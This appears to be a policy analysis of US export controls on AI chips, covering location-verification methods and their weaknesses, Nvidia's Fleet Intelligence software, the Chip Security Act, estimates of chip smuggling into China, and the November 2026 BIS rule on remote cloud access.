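A chip can respond slowly even when it is where its owner says it is. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that could pass through Stockholm and Munich, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. It also gives an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. To reduce false alarms, the unsigned note recommends taking about 20 consecutive measurements and using only the fastest, since temporary congestion can only add time. It also proposes flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

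More elaborate systems estimate the chip's location instead of only setting a maximum distance. They combine measurements from several landmarks with data on how long messages usually take between known places. The unsigned note cites research that used 80 landmarks and achieved errors under 100 km in Europe. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) expects accuracy of about 20 miles at best.

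The extra precision makes the method somewhat less secure. A system calibrated to ordinary delays will place a chip too close if its owner has an unusually fast private line. The simple bound avoids this weakness at fiber speed because it is already calculated for a perfectly straight cable with no added delays. The cruder calculation is therefore safer for detecting smuggling to China, where an error of a few hundred kilometers often doesn't matter.

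### Keys, landmarks and silent chips

The delay calculation is useful only if the reply comes from the chip. Anyone who copied the chip's secret key could have a computer in Johor answer for a chip in Shenzhen. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's key is on the silicon and difficult to remove. But smugglers have physical access to the chips, which *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns might be enough to extract a key. The paper proposes identifying a chip by its physical characteristics instead.

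*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* tested a fingerprint of this kind combined with network timing. The method narrowed a B200's location to 79 km in a region with many landmarks, but only to 298 km for an older V100 whose nearest honest landmark was farther away. It works on rented chips without access to Nvidia's keys, but the owner can still switch the chip off or block the test.

The landmarks must also be trustworthy. Research cited by IAPS found that an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift an estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would improve accuracy there, but the Chinese government could gain physical access to them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that an independent organization certified by BIS operate the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia runs the servers for its own system and also profits from the sales that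 the system is supposed to police.

The chip must also be powered and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method gives little information during shipping and storage, when chips cannot answer a challenge. This is a serious gap, because the known schemes mostly move servers before anyone uses them. US authorities can follow part of that journey with tracking devices hidden in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

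After a diverted chip reaches China, its new owner can keep it offline or block its connection to the landmarks. A missing response therefore has to count as a failed check, which requires a registry of the chips that should respond and inspectors to follow up. Under such a system, the 2,400 H100s that a broker allegedly kept in Malaysia in case of an inspection would have passed while they were running there. The system would have raised an alarm when they stopped responding, too late to prevent the shipment but perhaps months before the next inspection. The replica servers in the Super Micro case could not have signed a challenge.

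Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective. CSET considers pings, supplemented by physical inspections, the most robust and feasible option, and expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. But it also argues that the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. CSET's more reserved assessment seems better, because a failed check has several possible explanations that someone still has to investigate, and a successful check cannot identify a remote customer in China.

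### Satellite positioning and geofencing

Satellite positioning such as GPS is an alternative to measuring signal delay and can locate a receiver to within a few meters, but the receiver calculates its position from signals that anyone can imitate. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers built a device that fakes GPS signals for about $200. In another, researchers at the University of Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. Satellite signals also penetrate data center walls poorly, and chips have little room for an antenna.

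Europe's Galileo satellites add a cryptographic signature to their signals, which makes them harder to fake. The unsigned note suggests using these signals to supplement network timing for data centers near the border of a restricted country, where timing alone is too imprecise. The owner would have to install an antenna, so this is more practical for a cooperative company than for a suspected smuggler.

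Location verification only reports where a chip might be, while geofencing makes the chip respond to its location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would determine their own location and restrict their operation in areas subject to export controls. A milder version would only slow the links between chips until the owner explained the location reading.

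Geofencing would not depend on BIS having enough investigators, but mistakes would do much more harm. If a damaged undersea cable forces traffic onto a longer route, a location check produces a false alarm, while a geofence could shut down a lawful data center. The chip would also need protection against owners who tamper with its software, and a secure way to measure the time since its last successful check. The unsigned note supports automatic restrictions only after thorough testing of the location system, and possibly only on chips with new hardware protections.

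### Nvidia's software and the cost of landmarks

Attestation, the step in which the chip proves its identity, is already in commercial use. Nvidia designed it to let customers running sensitive work on someone else's machines confirm that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows software checking that all the H100s in a server, and the switches connecting them, have the expected configuration. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies also use network timing to check that data stays in a required country.

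Developers have combined the two in a rudimentary prototype for the H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers rented from Google's cloud service, so a landmark network may not need its own buildings or machines. The prototype shows that a chip can respond when its owner cooperates, but it is weaker evidence that the system would withstand an owner trying to deceive it.

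In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built an optional software feature that could indicate which country a chip was in (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, The Standard). Customers would install the software themselves, mainly to monitor their chips' performance, and it would estimate location from the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia made the product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026.

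TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence as a read-only program with public source code that collects data on the server and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The software supports the H100's generation, but includes cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The H100s and H200s that appear in many smuggling cases therefore get a weaker check, without attestation.

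On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that the software would no longer be optional for "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not given a start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, around 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips that Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. A fake neocloud could install it on the chips it keeps and leave it off those it sells without being detected, unless Nvidia compares the results with its sales records.

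Setting up a wider system looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. In 2024, IAPS expected several dozen landmarks to be enough to detect smuggling, and estimated that setting up and running everything for several years would cost less than $1 million. The later estimate assumes many more landmarks and a much higher price for each one.

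Even the highest cost estimate works out to $12.50 a year per chip for a fleet of one million, a tiny fraction of a chip's price. The total would hardly rise as the number of chips grew, unlike the cost of inspections. But it leaves out the cost of investigators, who would have to follow up on failed checks.

Researchers disagree more about how long a location verification system would take to develop than about how much it would cost. Avellar and Grunewald think one could be working in about a year, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. Scher and Thiergart rate ping-based tracking as highly feasible but estimate two to four years. Nvidia's release supports the shorter estimates for basic software. Securing the system against hostile owners could take longer.

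### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. The original bill would have given the industry 180 days to add a location check to exported AI chips. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill unanimously in March 2026.

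The committee's text of the revised bill, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic on-site audits would qualify, so Commerce could comply without requiring any pings, even though the bill is known as a tracking law. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which would give an owner time to prepare, and the Malaysian case supports this objection.

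The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. He summarized their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to the magazine. It has since decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least for basic checks on cooperative customers.

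Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that knowing where a chip is is of little use without knowing who controls it. This is correct, but it is a reason to check users as well as location, because a chip in Shenzhen is a problem whoever controls it.

On December 3, 2026, the Chip Security Act cleared the last known obstacle to its inclusion in the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it that day, after House and Senate leaders had agreed. People familiar with the negotiations said the text had changed little. As of December 4, the Act was likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it had done every year for half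 a century, and the president had to sign it.

### Back doors and remote shutdown

In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways to bypass the security of a device's owner) in its H20 chip, according to TechInformed. The regulator cited American proposals for location tracking and was also concerned about remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware" that even a well-intentioned secret back door is a dangerous vulnerability, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*.

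Nvidia's interests partly overlap with Beijing's here. Foreign customers who distrust American chips may buy fewer of them, and a legal requirement to track chips could strengthen Huawei's sales pitch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology.

Some American critics compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read users' messages. Supporters reply that a location check gives nobody access to data. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies would hold the location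 data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also says the bill's text rules out requiring kill switches or geofencing. Data centers with no internet connection could use on-site audits instead.

This convincingly answers the comparison with the Clipper Chip, since signing a random number does not expose a customer's data. It is less reassuring about remote shutdown. A foreign buyer has to trust that a later firmware update or a later Congress will not add restrictions, and IAPS itself lists disabling chips as something regulators could do with location data. Public source code for the monitoring program lets customers see what it collects, but not what the chip's firmware can do.

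Location checks could also make American chips easier to buy. IAPS argues that they might reduce the need for broad export bans and license requirements, and AI Frontiers suggests that they could help countries with a high risk of smuggling obtain chips. Customers would benefit only if BIS eased access in exchange for the checks. Under its case-by-case review, a buyer in Malaysia that agreed to regular checks could offer BIS more than a signed promise about where its chips would stay.

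## How many restricted chips get through

Nobody records how many restricted chips enter China, and exported chips don't routinely transmit their location, so researchers have to infer the number from court cases, press investigations, dealers' advertisements and customs records. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate's 90% range runs from 290,000, enough to fill about 36,000 eight-chip H100 servers, to 1.6 million.

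### Adding up known cases

The most direct way to estimate how many restricted chips get through is to add up the chips in every alleged case. Epoch AI's list for 2024 and 2025 has 12 entries and leaves out attempts known to have failed. The entries total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, which is around a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself.

Two entries account for almost 90% of that total. The Super Micro case contributes 141,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that all $2.5 billion of Company-1's servers were sent to China. Megaspeed, the Singaporean importer, contributes 111,000. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, so Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as diverted or missing. Some of these chips could have been in storage or in transit.

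Epoch AI's list is already out of date. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged another computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle over $300 million of servers, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The news site The Information then alleged that a network around Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That would be about 50% more chips than on Epoch AI's whole list. Reuters could not verify the allegation.

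The Information's $7.5 billion figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's count. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports that the figure includes $4.6 billion of chips imported through Megaspeed, about the value of all the company's known imports. If all of those chips went to China, Nvidia could not have found 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites unless they left after the count.

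The total for known cases depends heavily on what evidence a researcher accepts. A stricter standard gives a far smaller number, such as the roughly $15 million in chips that C4ADS found named in documents.

### From detected to undetected smuggling

Known cases leave out whatever journalists and investigators have missed. They also include allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. Epoch AI corrects for both, and in simplified form the calculation is:

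total smuggled = alleged quantity × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

For the first correction, Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, then discounts individual cases further. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of the Super Micro servers went to China, and allows the Megaspeed quantity to be as low as zero.

The second correction matters more. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that 25% of smuggling has come to light. It gives the 90% range as 10% to 80% in its main text, but 10% to 60% in a note. Suppose that half of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 141,000, really arrived. The total then depends on the detection rate:

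| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,410,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 60% | 235,000 |
| 80% | 176,000 |

Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each input's range and collects the results. The median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the 90% range is 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the spread in the table.

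Epoch AI chose the 25% detection rate mainly by analogy, using estimates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but the known total comes mostly from two very large cases. Multiplying that total by four overstates undetected smuggling if investigators are more likely to notice large schemes than small ones, but could understate it if the best-organized large schemes are still undiscovered.

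### Counting dealers and their stock

Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise. This lets researchers estimate the trade from the buyers' side by multiplying the number of dealers by the average number of chips each one sells in a year.

CNAS used this method in June 2025 to estimate smuggling in 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 dealers advertising restricted chips, and CNAS assumed the true number could be half or double that, giving a range of 38 to 150. From reported orders, it assumed that a dealer sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips per dealer a year, which gives a total of roughly 118,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

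Epoch AI adapted this model for 2025. It widened the range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because reporters had published fewer counts that year. It also allowed for much larger dealers during the months when the US government blocked H20 sales, after the *Financial Times* reported that one dealer had moved almost $400 million of chips. It assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and scaled up the result to include the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

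CNAS also counted advertisements. It ran automated searches of two shopping sites and a forum, checked each result by hand, and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Some sellers on the forum stated their stock, which averaged around 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling single chips. Applying these averages to every listing gives 98,400 chips, and CNAS puts the implied stock at around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

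That is the weakest of these figures. Some listings were probably fake, and two dealers can advertise the same server. Big buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers rather than respond to advertisements. We also can't infer a dealer's annual sales from its stock on one date. CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, and they support little beyond that.

Epoch AI's headline estimate of 660,000 is a weighted average of its two simulations, with more weight on the one that starts from known cases. Averaging produced a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than either simulation's own. The narrower range would be justified if the two had independent sources of error. But both rely on many of the same press investigations, and five cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

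### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

A shipment between two countries should appear twice in customs data, as one country's export and the other's import. A large mismatch between these "mirror" records can be a sign of smuggling. In a September 2026 comparison, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

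Smuggling would fit this pattern, because a Chinese importer has little reason to hide a server from Chinese customs, while an exporter in Malaysia without a US license has a strong one. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* describes a shipment of 30 servers, declared as ordinary electronic goods, that officials found at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026. If the shipment had reached China, Malaysia's statistics would not have shown a server export.

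Malaysia also imported plenty of hardware that could have been diverted. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The $3.2 billion gap equals less than two months of imports from Taiwan at that rate, though data centers in Malaysia were also buying heavily.

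There are also innocent explanations for such a gap:

- **Indirect routes:** A server made in Malaysia may travel through Singapore or Hong Kong. Malaysia may record the first stop as its destination, while China records where it was made. CFR's *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that trade through Hong Kong has long distorted the matching records of the United States and China.
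- **Free trade zones:** Goods that only pass through a zone may not count as Malaysian exports at all.
- **Classification:** One customs office may record a machine as a server and the other as computer parts.
- **Value and timing:** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

Freight costs and shipping dates cannot explain the gap between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Indirect routes are a more serious possibility, because Malaysia makes servers itself. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that Super Micro's new plant in Johor can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also assembles racks there. China could lawfully buy ordinary servers from such plants, and if those servers were shipped through Hong Kong, the records would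 show a similar gap. A matching excess in Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong or Singapore would support this explanation.

CFR cautions that mirror data alone cannot separate the possible causes of a mismatch, and Epoch AI claims only that its finding is consistent with smuggling. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers at the Super Micro case's average price, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The number would be lower if importers declared black-market prices. Adding it to the 660,000 could count some servers twice, because Epoch AI's list of cases may already include them. The comparison is still useful because it does not depend on prosecutors or journalists detecting smuggling.

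### Why the estimates differ

In October 2023, CNAS researchers estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. By June 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of about 20,000 to 800,000. A month later, the Epoch AI newsletter *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) still put the number at tens of thousands. In spring 2026, the ChinaTalk newsletter *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the CNAS estimate through 2025.

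| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | Uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

CNAS's figure of 140,000 is the number of chips smuggled in a single year, while Epoch AI's 660,000 measures computing power smuggled over two years, so the almost fivefold difference doesn't show how much smuggling grew. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's chip count is only about 20% higher than CNAS's.

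Different assumptions about the mix of chips explain part of the remaining difference. CNAS assumed that a third of its estimated 140,000 smuggled chips were A100s, which have about a third of an H100's computing power, so Epoch AI converts CNAS's estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100-equivalent. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips grew by two thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled.

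More evidence was also available for the later estimates. CNAS had considered a second route, in which fake cloud companies in Asia place large orders directly with server builders and pass on some of the chips. It gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale alongside the dealers. The two largest entries on Epoch AI's list both resemble this route. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. Another indictment may change the estimate by a similar amount.

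### Smuggled chips within China's total

Smuggling is one of three ways in which China acquires chips. ChinaTalk estimated what each had supplied:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 25% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 25% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 50% |

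The smuggled share is about a third at Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000, and anywhere from about a fifth to well over half within its 90% range. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents also includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A separate ChinaTalk analysis started from how much compute Chinese AI services need and also reached 2.8 million. This agreement is weak support for the figure because it depends on an assumed utilization rate. The analysis found a minimum need of about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that Chinese companies use only 20% of their capacity. At 30%, the total would have been under 1.9 million.

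Legal imports are more useful than their share suggests, because nearly half of their computing power comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which run models much better than their rating implies. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 but only 6% of its capacity for running models.

Some of the Chinese-designed chips also depended on evading the controls. Huawei's Ascends make up over three quarters of that category, and CNAS cites reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million dies for them. ChinaTalk's count of Ascends would require about 1.9 million dies, so TSMC may have supplied most of them. Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI counts these chips as smuggled, although a foreign foundry made the dies for a company on the US Entity List. If TSMC made all the Ascend dies, more than 60% of the chips in China would have been obtained through some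 form of evasion.

There is no comparable estimate of smuggling in 2026. Epoch AI is unsure whether it has grown, because authorities have disrupted several large operations and US rules on legal sales have loosened. Legal sales have not surged in response. AFP reported in November that difficult approval conditions and weak demand from Beijing were holding back sales of the H200, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Tom's Hardware reports that China has made exceptions to its own restrictions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

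China's own chip production is not closing the compute gap either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

### Whether the leakage is large

CNAS concluded in 2025 that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine US attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* goes further and describes the controls as systematically circumvented. The case that the controls are failing is strongest if their goal is to keep Chinese developers from getting enough good chips for a major AI project. Epoch AI compares 660,000 H100-equivalents with the total compute that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Chinese developers also clearly want American chips. According to CNAS, only two of the 22 notable models that developers working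 only in China had produced by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

But the comparison with xAI overstates what any one developer in China can do. xAI controls its own chips, while smugglers sell to many buyers, often a few hundred chips at a time. ChinaTalk is also unsure how well smuggled chips work in large clusters that Nvidia will not service.

Others judge the controls by the size of the American lead, and by that measure the leakage is modest. Smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Excluding those chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Five American companies owned 71%. On these figures, smuggling cut those five companies' advantage over China from roughly 14 to 1 to roughly 9 to 1. The world is also adding compute quickly. Epoch AI estimates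 that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, three times the median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

American companies would have outspent their Chinese rivals anyway, so a large American lead does not prove that the controls caused it. A better test would compare China's stock with what its companies would have bought without the controls, but nobody can observe that. CNAS holds that the controls still constrain Chinese companies significantly, although leaks have made them less effective, and this is the most defensible reading of the numbers. Smuggling may have increased China's stock by half, which is a serious failure of enforcement, but the stock is still small compared with America's.

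Neither measure suits a control meant to keep chips from China's military, because even a few servers getting through can defeat that aim without affecting national totals.

Nvidia maintained that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", as TechRadar's *No AI GPU no problem* quotes it, and later called smuggling claims "far-fetched". Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that in October 2025 Nvidia also denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Nvidia has since confirmed that it put Megaspeed on a block list in 2025, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*.

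These denials use a different standard, which presumes the controls work until someone proves that particular chips were diverted. They no longer hold up even by that standard, because Alan Hao Hsu, in Operation Gatekeeper, and one of the Super Micro defendants have both pleaded guilty. The pleas show that some chips were diverted, though they do not confirm an estimate of 660,000.

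## Renting compute across the boundary

A Chinese company can use restricted chips by renting time on them in another country instead of smuggling them in. Such rentals appeared to be legal until November 2026, and available estimates suggest that they gave Chinese companies at least as much computing power as smuggling did. BIS now requires a license for large rentals from data centers outside the United States. It also maintains that some of the chips used in earlier rentals already needed a license at the time.

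### Why rental escaped the chip rules

The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology, and a rented chip stays where it is. In guidance on cloud computing quoted by WilmerHale, BIS concluded that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider does not ship or transmit any item to the user.

The headquarters test of 2023 did not clearly change this. National Law Review points out that BIS did not expressly apply the test's phrase "for an entity" to chips whose computing power someone rents out. A Chinese company could not buy B200s for its Malaysian subsidiary, but it could apparently rent B200s from a Malaysian company that had bought them. The AI Diffusion Rule's restrictions on AI models might have limited such rentals, but BIS never enforced them.

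Chinese developers have made extensive use of this option. TechSpot reports that they lease capacity from non-Chinese operators that own and run the data centers. It quotes a Singapore-based data center executive who calls this "an obvious choice" for customers who want the best hardware and a legally compliant arrangement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Chinese customers have also signed five- to seven-year contracts for much of the capacity that operators are building in Southeast Asia.

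At least eleven government-linked organizations have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An article by Michelle Nie of CNAS, excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), reports that Shenzhen University used A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud service, and that this became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

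A developer that rents chips instead of smuggling them pays no black-market premium, and the operator can get Nvidia's support because it bought the chips openly. Renting was also less restricted than buying under license. Licenses for H200s reportedly cap each Chinese customer at 75,000 chips, but no such cap applied to rentals, even of the Blackwell chips that Nvidia is barred from selling to China.

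### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's researcher asked all four major American providers, and none gave a figure. Estimates therefore depend on press reports, tender documents and companies' financial statements.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound comes from starting with all the AI chips sold and removing those that Chinese customers could not be renting:

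| Step | H100-equivalents remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 through 2025 | About 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services | About 16 million |
| Remove compute that cloud providers have set aside for leading American AI developers | About 11 million |
| Sort Nvidia's smaller customers and keep the chips available for rent | About 9 million |

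The upper bound of nine million covers everything that customers worldwide could rent, so it is a poor guide to Chinese use. The lower bound, which is the total of the rentals that journalists have reported, is more informative. King thinks the real amount is probably close to that total if the reports are accurate. The total could be too low, because many rentals go unreported, or too high, because an announced deal may include chips that the operator has not yet installed.

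ChinaTalk's median estimate of the compute Chinese companies have abroad is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation assigns a range to each known cluster that Chinese companies have built or reserved abroad, adds ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, and multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. Southeast Asia contributes the most, and the largest uncertainty is the size of one cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The multiplier is largely a guess, as in the estimates of smuggling.

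If ChinaTalk's median is right, renting adds about 56% to the computing power Chinese companies can get from the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. King puts the increase at 80% or more for about the same amount of rented compute, which implies a smaller starting stock. On ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese companies rent more than twice as much compute as smugglers have brought in.

The delay in communicating with distant data centers seems unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using this compute for large training runs, although ChinaTalk sees it as a reason to doubt that they can. The chips constantly exchange results during training, but they do so inside the data center. The developer in China mainly has to send the training data and collect the finished model, and a delay of some milliseconds hardly matters for either. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models this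 way already. A more plausible obstacle, raised in a reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article, is that Chinese law restricts sending users' data abroad.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access on November 15, 2026, and it took effect four days later. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

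The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, still applies to hardware. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers covered items needs a license if they know the items are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China, another D:5 country or Macau. BIS decides on applications case by case, and none of the usual license exceptions apply. BIS can also notify a particular company that it needs a license for specified items and destinations.

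The covered items are the advanced chips in entry 3A090, the computers in 4A090, other products containing such chips, and related software and technology. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a client note from a Chinese law firm, lists Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300 and AMD's MI300X among the covered chips. Less powerful chips do not count toward the total, even if a customer uses them for AI.

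The rule covers data centers in any foreign country, including those run by American operators. It does not cover data centers inside the United States because, according to National Law Review, chips installed there have not been exported. This is a large omission, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A Chinese company that loses access to a cluster in Johor may still be able to rent one in Texas, although the American provider could refuse.

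The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which BIS considers less of a security threat, is narrow. The data center must provide computing power only for such a system, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and it may not generate new content. A shopping site's recommendation engine could qualify unless it also writes product descriptions.

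### The threshold in hardware

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips that the customers can use:

aggregate TPP = (number of chips of type 1 × TPP of type 1) + (number of chips of type 2 × TPP of type 2) + …

For H100s, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. So 757 of them stay within the threshold, at 11,984,824, and the 758th takes the total to 12,000,656. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

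| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
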